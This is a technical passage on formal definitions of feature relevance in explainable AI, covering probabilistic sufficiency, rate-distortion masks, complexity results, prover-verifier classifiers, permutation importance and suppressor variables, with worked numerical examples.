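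Models that agree on every real case can get different explanations if we allow all combinations of feature values. For example, the models f = x2 + c(x1 − x2) all equal x2 when x1 = x2, but at (1, 1) both features are necessary for c = 10 and only x1 is relevant for c = 1. Restricting the inputs to those that can occur gives the same explanation for all of these models.

One can add constraints to the logical problem so that the solver considers only realistic inputs. Cooper and Amgoud studied abductive explanations under such constraints in 2023. A rule such as "nobody under 16 has a driving licence" is easy to write down, but nobody can list all the rules that separate real photographs from noise. Checking sufficiency only on training data also avoids impossible inputs, but it leaves out all the possible inputs that nobody recorded.

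The range allowed for a feature can decide whether it is relevant, even if the application and the model's weights stay the same. Alice's credit score was necessary for her refusal because scores can go up to 850. If the scale stopped at 690, changing her credit score alone could bring her to only 99 points, and she would pass only if her income or education changed as well. Either of those changes could get her approved without a change in her credit score, so the credit score would be irrelevant.

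Rare exceptions cause problems even when every input is possible. Suppose a bank's model approves anyone with a good income except the holder of one particular account number out of a million. For an approved applicant, income alone doesn't guarantee approval, so the only abductive explanation is {income, account number}. Both features are therefore necessary, and each gets a sufficiency score of ½. If half of all applicants have a good income and account numbers are random, SHAP gives income about ½ and the account number almost 0.

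Most people who wanted to know why she got the loan would prefer SHAP's explanation. But an auditor looking for hidden rules would want to know that one account number can block an approval, and SHAP's score for it would be too small to notice.

Image classifiers probably contain many exceptions of this kind. If changing a single pixel to some extreme value can alter the label, that pixel is a contrastive explanation by itself and must appear in every abductive explanation. The more such pixels there are, the closer the guarantee comes to requiring the whole image, which would be correct but useless to someone who wanted to know what the classifier had responded to. A common workaround is to require only that the chosen features preserve the prediction with high probability.

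## Relevance as a high probability of keeping the prediction

In the bank model that turns down one account number in a million, the account number is necessary for every approval, because a guarantee allows no exceptions. One can relax the guarantee by asking only that the chosen features nearly always keep the prediction. Let x be the input to explain and z a random input. A set S of features is δ-relevant if

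P(f(z) = f(x) | zS = xS) ≥ δ.

In other words, if we hold the features in S at their actual values and draw the others at random, the prediction stays the same with probability at least δ. The user chooses δ, which is now a probability rather than a tolerance for changes in the output. With δ = 0.95, income alone is enough to explain the approval, since the prediction changes for only one account number in a million.

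Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied this definition for yes-or-no features that are independent and equally likely to take either value. With δ = 1, the definition becomes exact sufficiency. For the fire alarm at (1, 1), fixing no features keeps the prediction with probability 3/4, because the alarm rings for three of the four possible inputs. Fixing either detector alone keeps it with probability 1. If δ is above 3/4, the smallest relevant sets are {smoke} and {heat}, the same as the abductive explanations.

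If δ is 3/4 or less, the smallest relevant set is empty, because the alarm rings with probability at least δ even when no features are fixed. Similarly, if a bank approves 96% of applicants, then at δ = 0.95 every approval would have an empty explanation, while refusals would still have informative ones. An explanation includes features only if δ is greater than the proportion of all inputs that receive the same output.

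This kind of relevance also has a contrastive version. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) calls a set of features contrastive to degree δ if redrawing them while holding all the others fixed changes the prediction with probability at least δ. The paper cites experiments in which sets of this general kind helped people predict a model's output better than additive scores did.

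### Rate and distortion

If a model returns a score, almost any change to the input will alter the output slightly, so it makes more sense to ask how far the score moves. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen, Hauch and Kutyniok measure this by the expected distortion

D(S) = E[½ (f(x) − f(y))²],

where y agrees with x on S and has random values elsewhere. The rate R(ε) is the size of the smallest set whose distortion is at most ε. The terms come from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how much of a signal one must keep to reconstruct it within a given error.

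*Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) illustrates the idea with a game. Alice has a picture that a classifier labels "monkey", but she may send Bob only a limited number of pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the classifier. The relevant pixels are the ones Alice should send if she wants Bob to get the same answer.

For a yes-or-no output, the squared change is either 0 or 1, so D(S) is half the probability that the prediction changes. A set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2. In the alarm example, the distortion is 1/8 for the empty set and 0 for each detector alone.

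Distortion also accounts for how much the output changes, which the sufficiency scores ignored. If the inputs are fair coin flips and f = 100x1 + x2, then at (1, 1) holding x1 leaves a distortion of 1/4, while holding x2 leaves 2,500. In the regression tree where SHAP gave the decisive feature 1 a score of zero, the distortion is 5/16 with nothing held, 1/16 with feature 2 held and 0 with feature 1 held. Distortion squares the changes, so they cannot cancel as they did in SHAP. But if the user accepts a distortion of 1/16, feature 2 alone is also good enough.

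Wäldchen and colleagues point out that their definition uses much the same averages as Shapley values but for a different task. Shapley's formula divides a total among the features, whereas their task is to find a small group of features that reaches a required value. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, consider looking for a group an advantage for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. However, an insurance customer can't learn from the result how many pounds each feature added to her premium.

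### Adding a feature can make a set worse

Suppose a lender approves everyone except people who have debts and no guarantor. Let x1 be 1 for an applicant with debts and x2 be 1 for an applicant with a guarantor. The model is then "x1 implies x2", which is false only at (1, 0). The decision to explain is for an applicant who has both debts and a guarantor, and the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

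| Features held | Probability of keeping the approval |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| {debts} | 1/2 |
| {guarantor} | 1 |
| {debts, guarantor} | 1 |

Holding her debts fixed lowers the probability from 3/4 to 1/2, because it removes the debt-free applicants, who all get approved. At δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore relevant, but its superset {debts} is not. This never happens with exact guarantees, because a sufficient set stays sufficient when one adds features to it.

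The one-pass search for an abductive explanation relied on that property, and without it the search can stop too early. Suppose a machine passes inspection when its two sensors agree, and each sensor is on with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Both are on, so the machine passes. Holding both sensors keeps the result with probability 1, but holding just one keeps it with probability 0.1, since the other is usually off. Holding neither keeps it with probability 0.82, because both are usually off. At δ = 0.8, a search that starts with both sensors and tries dropping one at a time can drop neither, so it returns both, even though the empty set also meets the threshold.

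"Minimal" can therefore mean either that no single feature can be removed or that no smaller subset qualifies. The two meanings are equivalent for exact guarantees but not for probabilistic ones. Removing either sensor from {1, 2} leaves a set that doesn't qualify, but removing both leaves the empty set, which does. Confirming that no smaller subset qualifies may require checking every subset.

Averaging over all inputs removes this problem. Bassan and colleagues define a global score for S by drawing x at random, calculating the probability that S keeps its prediction, and taking the average. For the lender, this gives 5/8 for the empty set, 3/4 for either feature alone and 1 for both. They prove that adding a feature never lowers this score, whatever the model. For yes-or-no outputs, suppose a proportion p of the inputs that agree on S have output 1. Two of these inputs drawn at random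 have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². This expression is convex in p, so splitting the group by another feature can raise its average value but not lower it.

With the global score, dropping features one at a time leads to a qualifying set that contains no smaller qualifying set. But the number of such sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. Each set also describes the model as a whole, so it may not help the applicant with debts, who asked about her own case.

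### How hard it is to find a small relevant set

Finding a small δ-relevant set involves searching through sets of features and counting the inputs that keep the prediction. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 2^100 possible sets, and checking even one of them exactly may require counting over a huge number of inputs.

Computer scientists classify the two tasks separately. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly verify a proposed solution to confirm a "yes", such as whether any setting of a logical formula's variables makes it true. PP contains problems that amount to asking whether more than half of the settings make the formula true. NP^PP contains the problems for which one could quickly verify a proposed solution if given the answers to PP problems. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any δ of at least ½ but less than 1, deciding whether a relevant set of at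 most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it, including some problems of planning under uncertainty.

In practice, nobody needs to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.9499, so Wäldchen and colleagues also consider a version with a gap γ, which only requires separating sets whose probability is at least δ from sets whose probability is below δ − γ. This makes the counting manageable, because one can estimate the probability by sampling. With a gap of 0.1, their formula gives 220 random inputs for an error probability of at most 1/3, and about 920 for at most 1%. These numbers don't depend on how many features the model has.

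The search remains hard even with the gap. Returning all d features is always correct, and this set is at most d times larger than the smallest correct one. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest unless P = NP, which most researchers believe is false. With 10,000 features and α = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000, so even very loose guarantees are impossible if P ≠ NP.

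The proof builds a model around a logical formula. The model outputs 1 if certain inputs encode a solution to the formula, or if all of a very long list of other inputs are 1. The input to explain is all ones. If the formula has a solution, fixing a fairly small set of features that encodes it keeps the output at 1 with high probability. If it has none, nearly the whole list must be fixed. Even a rough estimate of the smallest set's size would be enough to decide whether the formula has a solution, and deciding that is a standard example of a hard problem.

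Neural networks of moderate size can represent such models, so the theorem applies to them too. This means that if a method returns 500 pixels, there is no general way to know whether 50 would have been enough. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a network trained on photographs.

Relaxing the guarantee can also make a problem harder. For decision trees, one can find an abductive explanation in polynomial time. But Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Arenas and others that, for the same trees, finding a δ-relevant set that contains no smaller δ-relevant set is NP-hard, even when each feature is a fair coin flip. The global version is again easier. Bassan and colleagues show that one can find such a set in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the distribution is a fixed table of data, the same is true for any model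 that runs in polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the local problem stays NP-hard even with a table.

### Masks, and the search in practice

Researchers turned to approximate methods from the beginning. Kolek and colleagues trace the idea of optimising a mask to work by Fong and Vedaldi in 2017, which looked either for the smallest deletion that makes a class score collapse or for the largest deletion that leaves it alone. The 2019 rate-distortion method follows the latter. It replaces the choice of a set by a mask s, which gives each feature a number between 0 and 1. The altered input is

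y = s·x + (1 − s)·n,

feature by feature, where n is random noise. A feature with s = 1 keeps its value and one with s = 0 becomes noise. The method then uses gradient descent to minimise D(s) + λ·(s1 + … + sd), where a larger λ favours smaller masks.

Each step requires the expected distortion over all possible noise. Macdonald, Wäldchen, Hauch and Kutyniok approximated it with assumed density filtering, which passes the mean and variance of the noise through the network one layer at a time. A weighted sum of normally distributed values is also normally distributed, but the network's units then replace negative values with zero, so their outputs are not. The technique computes the new mean and variance and treats the outputs as normally distributed.

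They tried the method on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with a network that was 99% accurate, and on colour photographs from STL-10, with one that was 93.5% accurate. For a picture of a 6, the mask highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a 6 from a 0 or an 8. To compare methods, they started with random images, restored the original pixels in order of relevance, and measured how quickly the score returned to its original value, averaging over 50 pictures from each dataset. On the digits, the score recovered faster than with any of the seven other methods, including SHAP and LIME. On the photographs, it recovered fastest when only a few pixels had been restored, but other methods did better as more were added.

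This test measures almost exactly what the method minimises. The results are good evidence that the approximations work, but they aren't evidence that this definition of relevance is better than another.

λ controls the size of the mask only indirectly, so Macdonald and colleagues fixed a limit k on the sum of the mask's entries and used Frank and Wolfe's 1956 algorithm. At each step, the algorithm uses the current slopes to estimate which entries would reduce the distortion most, builds a mask from at most k of them, and moves the current mask part of the way towards it, so the sum never exceeds k. A mask optimised for one k was often poor at other sizes, so they also averaged the masks for several values of k. This average beat the 2019 method at every size on the photographs.

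Another variant, which optimises the order of the features directly, gave the best results on the digits. It uses a table with a row and a column for every feature. This is feasible for the 784 pixels of a digit, but a photograph has 150,528 values, and the variant wasn't run on photographs.

When masks replace sets, an entry can be 0.5, which means that the pixel is half original and half noise. The definition of a δ-relevant set has no counterpart for such a pixel, and the value is neither a probability nor a share of the output. Macdonald and colleagues accept that individual values often mean little and that their order matters more.

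Later versions changed what counts as a feature. Kutyniok describes CartoonX, which applies the mask to wavelets, building blocks that represent an image's smooth regions and edges. She reports that it can show what a network relied on when it misclassified a picture. Kolek and colleagues describe a similar use for sound, to find out whether a classifier of musical instruments relied more on the signal's magnitude or its phase.

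### Guarantees from a prover and a verifier

Wäldchen also worked on a way to get guarantees without searching for the smallest set. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) describes a game between programs that are trained together. Merlin, the prover, receives the whole input and selects a few features. Arthur, the verifier, receives only those features and either outputs a class or abstains.

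Arthur's accuracy alone does not show that the features are relevant. Suppose the pictures show either boats or islands, and all of them contain both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island". Arthur would then always be right, although neither patch contains any information about whether the picture shows a boat or an island.

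The game therefore includes a second prover, Morgana, who selects features to make Arthur give the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know whether the features he receives come from her or from Merlin. If he relies on the code, Morgana can send him sky from a picture of a boat. He therefore has to stop using the code, and Merlin has to send features that occur with only one class. Two success rates then matter. Completeness is how often Arthur gets the right answer from Merlin's features, and soundness is how often he avoids a wrong answer from Morgana's.

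These rates help to bound the average precision of Merlin's features, which is the probability that another random input containing the same features belongs to the same class. This precision is close to δ-relevance, but it is averaged over inputs and uses the true class in place of the model's output. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) restates the guarantee for two classes: if Arthur and Morgana play as well as possible and still almost never defeat Merlin, his features determine the class for almost all of the data. High precision also means that the features carry much of the information about the class. With two equally common classes and a precision of 0.99, they carry at least 0.92 of the one bit needed to identify the class.

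Real programs don't play perfectly, so the usable bounds also depend on how well Morgana does compared with Merlin, and on a property of the data called asymmetric feature correlation. This correlation is high when misleading features are concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread widely over the other. Morgana can then fool Arthur only on those few inputs, so the measured soundness overstates the quality of the features.

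*Neural Concept Verifier* extends the game from raw inputs to encoded concepts, aiming to make it work at larger scale. But prover-verifier methods train a new classifier, Arthur, that is meant to be interpretable from the start. Their guarantees apply to Arthur, not to a model that a bank, for example, already has.

### What to put in place of the other features

The main objection to δ-relevance is that whether a set S is relevant depends on the distribution used to fill in the features outside S. For the alarm at (1, 1), the empty set preserves the prediction with probability 3/4 if the detectors behave like independent fair coins, but only about 0.02 if each goes off independently one day in a hundred. For the applicant with debts and a guarantor, the probability for {debts} is the proportion of indebted applicants who have guarantors, so whether {debts} is relevant depends on who applies.

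Relevance here also depends on how the missing features are filled in. A column that the model ignores, but that copies one it uses, can count as relevant if the missing features are drawn conditionally on the fixed ones, but not if they are drawn from their marginal distribution. Wäldchen and colleagues didn't have to choose between these rules, because the two agree when the features are independent coin flips. The rate-distortion version draws the missing features independently of the fixed ones, so it has the usual problem of evaluating the model on off-distribution inputs.

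Replacing pixels with noise, a constant colour or a blur produces pictures unlike the training data, and Kolek and colleagues take this problem seriously. They recommend using an in-painting network, which generates a plausible picture around the pixels that are kept fixed. They acknowledge that modelling the missing part of an image this way is not trivial.

Macdonald and colleagues used only noise as the filling, arguing that fillings adapted to the data can be "detrimental for uncovering the reasoning of a classifier". The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow shows how this could happen. Suppose we keep the wolf's pixels fixed and fill in the background with an in-painting network trained on the same pictures. Every wolf in those pictures stood in snow, so the network would probably paint snow and the classifier would still predict "wolf". The wolf's pixels would then count as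 relevant although the classifier doesn't use them. With noise instead of snow in the background, they would probably not count as relevant.

This is a strong argument for using noise, or at least for trying more than one filling, when checking what a classifier responds to. In-painting suits the different question of which part of a realistic picture is enough to predict the classifier's answer. The wolf is a correct answer to that question as long as wolves keep appearing in snow.

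Using only recorded data avoids artificial inputs, but conditioning on exact values then becomes a problem again. If no value in a column repeats, fixing that column's value leaves only one recorded input, so the prediction stays the same with probability 1 even if the model doesn't use the column.

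## Relevance as information about the outcome

Most of the definitions so far concern the model's output, so a feature can meet them even if it is unrelated to Y, the outcome the model is supposed to predict. They are little help to a biologist who hopes a model will help her find the cause of a disease. She wants to call a feature relevant only if knowing it helps predict who has the disease.

### With or without the other features

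Whether a feature helps to predict Y can depend on what else is known. A feature has a marginal association with Y if learning its value alone changes the probability of some value of Y. It has a conditional association with Y if learning its value changes that probability when the other features are already known. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a central distinction between measures of feature importance and notes that conditional association is much harder to estimate.

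One can measure both in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a feature's information about Y is the amount by which learning the feature reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let Y be whether the fire alarm rings, so that Y = x1 OR x2, and let the two detectors be independent fair coins. The alarm rings three quarters of the time, so the uncertainty about it is

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits.

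If the smoke detector is on, the alarm is ringing. If it is off, the alarm depends entirely on heat, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Learning the smoke reading alone reduces the average uncertainty about the alarm from about 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits, so it provides about 0.31 bits of information. For someone who already knows the heat reading, the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the smoke reading removes all of it.

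The conditional information can also be smaller than the marginal information, as when the detectors are copies of each other. The marginal information can even be zero, as in the last row of the table, which shows the machine that passes inspection when its two sensors agree, with each sensor now on half the time.

| Outcome Y | Information in x1 alone | Information in x1 given x2 |
|---|---|---|
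| x1 OR x2, independent coins | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits |
| x1 OR x2, x1 a copy of x2 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| x1 agrees with x2, independent coins | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In 1994, George John, Ron Kohavi and Karl Pfleger proposed definitions that cover all three rows. A feature is strongly relevant if it is associated with Y given all the other features, so dropping it loses information that they can't replace. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but is associated with Y given some subset, possibly empty, of the other features. Otherwise it is irrelevant. The copied detectors are weakly relevant, while the independent detectors and the sensors are strongly relevant. Because f does not appear in these definitions, they describe the data even if nobody has trained a model.

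### Permuting a feature, or refitting without it

Nobody knows the true probabilities for real data. People therefore train a model and measure how much its errors grow when they take a feature away. Let L be a loss, such as the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, and let X₋j be all the features except j. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, keeps the trained model and shuffles column j of the data to get X̃j:

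permutation importance of j = E[L(Y, f(X̃j, X₋j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

Leave-one-out importance trains another model, f₋j, without the feature:

leave-one-out importance of j = E[L(Y, f₋j(X₋j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

For the alarm with independent detectors, a model that predicts Y perfectly has zero squared error. Shuffling the smoke column makes the smoke reading wrong half the time, but this matters only when heat is off. The model is therefore wrong in a quarter of cases, and the permutation importance is 1/4. A model trained without the smoke column would predict 1/2 whenever heat is off, with a squared error of 1/4 in those cases and 0 in the others, so the leave-one-out importance is 1/8. The permutation importance is larger because the original model still relies on the smoke column after it is shuffled, while the other model was trained to predict without it.

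According to Burk and colleagues, importance scores can describe a single trained model, the learning algorithm that produced it, or the source of the data. Permutation importance computed on one fixed model describes that model. Leave-one-out importance compares two models, so it is more informative about the algorithm. It describes the data source only if both models predict about as well as possible.

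Correlated features cause problems for both measures. If Y is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1, and x1 and x2 both always equal Y, then all the earlier models f = x2 + c(x1 − x2) predict Y perfectly. But the permutation importance of x1 is c²/2, because shuffling x1 creates impossible inputs such as (1, 0). The importance is 0 when c = 0, 1/8 when c = 1/2 and 50 when c = 10.

Leave-one-out importance is zero for both columns, because either one is enough to predict the outcome. The zeros are correct as measures of conditional association, but anyone who deleted both columns because of them would have nothing left to predict from. Leaving out whole groups of features at once avoids this problem, provided one knows which features belong together.

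Another way to avoid impossible inputs is to replace Xj with a value drawn from its distribution given the other features. A copy of another feature then always gets its own value back, so its importance is zero for every c. This method requires a model of how the features depend on one another. The software that Burk and colleagues describe offers several such models, from one that assumes normally distributed features to one built on random forests, which is more flexible but slower.

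Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, class permutation importance as a heuristic that does not approach any meaningful property of the data source as the amount of data grows. They prefer leave-one-out importance and the conditional version of permutation, because both target a known quantity, the total Sobol index. With squared error, this is the average variance that remains in the best possible prediction once all the other features are fixed. In the alarm example, it is the 1/8 above. Such measures also help to find the Markov blanket of Y, the smallest set of features needed for the best prediction. The criticism of permutation importance is fair when the goal is to understand a disease, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to know what would happen to her one model if a column arrived scrambled.

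The accuracy of a measure meant to describe the data source is limited by the quality of the model used to compute it. Paillard and colleagues prove that the error in an estimate of leave-one-out importance depends mainly on how far the model falls short of the best possible one. Researchers often train several models and average their importance scores, which reduces random variation but not this shortfall. Averaging the models' predictions and then measuring importance on the combined model works better, because with squared error the combined model's error is never larger than the average error of its members. The paper's tests on standard benchmarks and on protein measurements from the UK Biobank, a large health study, supported this approach.

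### How noise improves a prediction

A feature with no marginal association can still be strongly relevant, as the two sensors showed. Suppressors are the most disputed features of this kind. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, return to an example that Haufe and others introduced in 2014 in a paper on linear models of brain data. Let Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

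X1 = Y + H1 and X2 = H2,

where H1 and H2 are normally distributed noise with mean 0 and variance 1. They are independent of Y but have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. X2 therefore consists of nothing but noise.

The best guess from X1 alone is its sign. This is right unless the noise pushes X1 across zero, so the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1, which is about 84%. Guessing from X2 alone is right half the time. Now subtract some multiple b of X2 from X1:

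X1 − bX2 = Y + (H1 − bH2).

The signal is still Y, but the noise has variance 1 − 2(0.8)b + b². This is smallest at b = 0.8, where it equals 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to 0.6, so the accuracy is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, which is about 95%. No other classifier does better on these data. The best weights are 1 and −0.8, or 0.78 and −0.62 when scaled so that their squares add up to 1.

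Take an input with X1 = 0.5 and X2 = 1. Going by X1 alone, Y is +1 with a probability of 73%. But when X2 is 1, the noise in X1 averages 0.8, which suggests that the signal was negative. The probability of +1 drops to 16%, and the model predicts −1. X2 has changed the prediction without having any marginal association with Y, because both X2 and Y affect X1. (In the language of causal diagrams, X1 is a collider.)

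Haufe and colleagues expect suppressors to be common in real data. In one of their examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model can predict the disease better from a blood pressure reading if it also uses the patient's age. Lighting can likewise be a suppressor when a model classifies objects in photographs.

They also point out that a suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. This is partly a matter of units, since recording X2 in units ten times larger makes its values ten times smaller and its weight ten times bigger. If we rescale both features to the same variance, X2 always gets the smaller weight in this example. But rescaling doesn't always make a suppressor's weight smaller than the others. Suppose two instruments each record Y plus the same noise H, with tiny errors of their own, and a third records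 H by itself. The best weights are ½, ½ and −1, and if H has variance 1, the third instrument still has the largest weight in magnitude after rescaling.

In the earlier savings example, X1 = Y − X2 and the model computes X1 + X2, so X2 cancels exactly and the output is Y, which is independent of X2. The same holds in the noisy example, where the covariance of X1 − 0.8X2 with X2 is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Haufe and colleagues conclude that it's unclear what people mean when they say a model "uses" a feature.

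### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to have what they call the statistical association property:

if a method gives feature j non-zero importance, then Xj and Y are not independent.

Under this condition, X2 must get zero in both examples. The condition is meant as a minimum requirement, not a full definition of importance. It doesn't determine how much X1 should get, and a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy it.

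*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores that popular methods give in the noisy example, for any correlation and any noise level. The table shows the scores from several methods for the model f = X1 − 0.8X2 in the case above. The scores for one prediction are for the input (0.5, 1), where f is −0.3.

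| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| SHAP with marginal averaging | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| SHAP with conditioning | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| Change needed to reach the nearest point where f = 0 | +0.18 | −0.15 |
| Accuracy lost by permuting the feature | 45 points | 17 points |
| Accuracy lost by refitting without the feature | 45 points | 11 points |
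| Average output given the feature alone | 0.48 | 0 |

Only the method in the last row gives X2 zero credit. LIME gives it nonzero credit because its weights are proportional to the gradient when f is linear. Conditioning does too, because learning X2 after X1 lowers the expected output from 0.48 to −0.3. Learning X2 first leaves the expected output at 0, and the Shapley formula averages the two changes. For this input, X2, which is noise, gets more than four times as much credit as X1, which contains the signal.

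The 11 points lost by refitting are how much worse the best predictor becomes without X2, not an artefact of the method. The statistical association property therefore excludes conditional association as a kind of relevance, however accurately one measures it. Researchers who use leave-one-out importance to look for the drivers of a disease face a problem, because the measure can also pick out suppressors, which belong to the Markov blanket. In the blood pressure example, it would pick out age, which no drug can change and which has no marginal association with the disease.

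Wilming and colleagues found a few methods that give X2 a score of zero. One plots the average output for each value of a feature, as in the last row, and another takes the standard deviation of that average. A third divides the share of the variation in Y that a linear model explains among the features, crediting each with its weight times its correlation with Y. X2 gets zero because it is uncorrelated with Y. If one instead retrains the model for every set of features, adding X2 to X1 raises the explained share from 0.50 to about 0.74, and X2 gets half the increase. All the methods that give X2 zero assess one feature at a time and use the training data.

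Experimental results match the formulas. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested methods on artificial data in which the researchers knew which features were informative. LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and several others failed to reject the suppressors.

A later benchmark, XAI-TRIS, consists of small noisy images containing T-shaped and L-shaped patterns, which a classifier must use to tell the classes apart. In one version, the noise in each pixel is independent. In the other, the noise is blurred, which correlates background pixels with nearby pixels of the shape and makes them suppressors. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) applied sixteen methods to the benchmark and checked how many of the top-ranked pixels belonged to the shapes. Precision was lower with blurred noise,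 and *EXACT* (2024) also reports a drop for the same kind of data.

Clark and colleagues then tried whitening, which transforms the features so that they are no longer correlated. Three of the five transformations brought the average precision almost back to its level with independent noise, but the gain varied considerably between explanation methods and between models. Whitening requires training a new model on the transformed images, so it can't explain a model already in use. Each new pixel value also contains a little of its neighbours, so its score is not strictly a score for the original pixel.

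It is an open question how often suppressors distort explanations of real models. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* describes the effect as hard to estimate and probably very different from one field to another. Real suppressors are also rarely pure noise, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that if X2 contained a trace of the signal, it would be unclear how much importance it should get. Importance can also be misattributed for reasons other than suppression. *Feature salience* found that attributions depended more on how conspicuous a watermark was than on how informative it was.

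### The case for crediting a suppressor

The obvious objection to the property is that the model uses X2. At (0.5, 1), X1 alone would indicate +1, but the model predicts −1 because of X2. An explanation that gave X2 zero relevance would omit the feature that decided the prediction. An engineer would also want to know that the model depends on X2, because shuffling that column would lower accuracy to 78%, below the 84% that a model could reach without it.

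Haufe and colleagues reply that, as mentioned earlier, the same weights can serve different purposes in different data. The noisy example shows this, because the same model is also best for quite different data. Suppose that X1 = Y + H1 as before, but X2 = −0.8Y + H2, and the two noise terms are independent. The best weights are again 1 and −0.8. X2 alone is now enough to predict Y correctly 79% of the time, and a high value is evidence that Y is −1, whereas in the original data a high value of X2 is evidence only about the noise in X1.

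The function f is identical in the two cases, so the gradient, Integrated Gradients and the nearest counterfactual are identical too. SHAP with marginal averaging also gives the same scores, because both features have an average of zero in both datasets. So any method that uses only f and the input can have the statistical association property only if it gives X2 a score of zero in both cases, including the one where X2 is informative.

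But the engineer only asked whether the output depends on X2, and it does, to exactly the same extent in both datasets. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses so that she can remove the others. They still claim that every common purpose of explanation, including checking models, requires the statistical association property. That seems too strong, because the property suits the biologist, who would waste money following up a suppressor as a possible cause, but would mislead the engineer.

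A large relevance score and a zero can both mislead someone who is checking a model for discrimination. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same distribution of ability, but an employer's test marks one group down by ten points. A hiring model that reads group membership can add the ten points back, so its output is unrelated to group. A model without that column would pass on the test's bias. Likewise, in the noisy example, the output has no correlation with X2 when the model reads X2, and a correlation of 0.57 when the model uses X1 alone. A rule against reading group membership would ban the fairer model. An auditor who saw only a large score for the column could not tell whether the model was penalising a group or correcting for a penalty, and one who saw a zero would not know that the model read the column.

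Tests that evaluate explanations by removing features don't help resolve this, because removing X2 makes predictions worse, which counts in favour of any method that marks X2 as relevant.

### Pattern methods

Haufe and others proposed a remedy for linear models in their 2014 paper. A weight describes how a feature enters the output. Their Pattern method reverses the direction and measures how each feature varies with the output, using the formula

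aj = Cov(Xj, f(X)) / Var(f(X)).

The output of f = X1 − 0.8X2 is Y plus noise of variance 0.36, so the output has variance 1.36. Its covariance with X1 is 2 − 0.64 = 1.36, and its covariance with X2 is 0. Dividing these covariances by the output variance gives the pattern (1, 0), which matches the coefficients of Y in X1 and X2.

This works because the model has removed all the noise that X1 shares with X2. If it hasn't, Pattern can fail the test it was designed to pass. For the simpler model f = X1, the variance is 2 and the covariance with X2 is 0.8, so Pattern gives X2 an importance of 0.4, even though X2 has no association with Y and the model doesn't read it. Developers often train models with a penalty on large weights, which can easily leave part of the noise in place. Haufe and colleagues do say that Pattern and its successors have the statistical association property only under certain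 conditions. This example shows that the property is safe to assume when the model is as good as the best linear one, but not when the model is arbitrary.

Pattern also depends on covariance, which misses many nonlinear relations. For the two sensors, the covariance of each with the result of the inspection is zero, so Pattern gives both zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. To explain a prediction, it goes through these steps:

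1. Fit a linear model to f around the input, as LIME does, and take its weights w.
2. Weight the training data so that cases close to the input count for more.
3. Calculate how each feature varies with the linear model's output in these weighted data, using the Pattern formula.

The calculation uses the linear model's output rather than the true outcome Y, because a result based on Y would describe the task instead of the model.

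Their small example has three independent hidden quantities, s1, s2 and d, and three features:

X1 = s1 + d, X2 = s2 − d, X3 = d.

The outcome is the sign of s1·s2. The best model computes (X1 − X3)(X2 + X3), so X3 serves only to remove d from the other two features. The slope in X3 is X1 − X2 − 2X3, which is usually not zero, and LIME, SHAP and the gradient all assign importance to X3. PatternLocal bases X3's score on its covariance with the linear model's output, which is proportional to w1 − w2 + w3. The slopes of this particular function always make that sum zero, so X3's score is zero.

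The derivation assumes that the features have the same covariances near the input as in the data as a whole, which is only true if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the weighting leaves a small, round cloud of cases in which the features are hardly correlated, and the formula returns roughly the weights w, including the one for the suppressor X3. A wider neighbourhood reduces this problem but makes the explanation less local, so PatternLocal shares LIME's difficulty in choosing a width.

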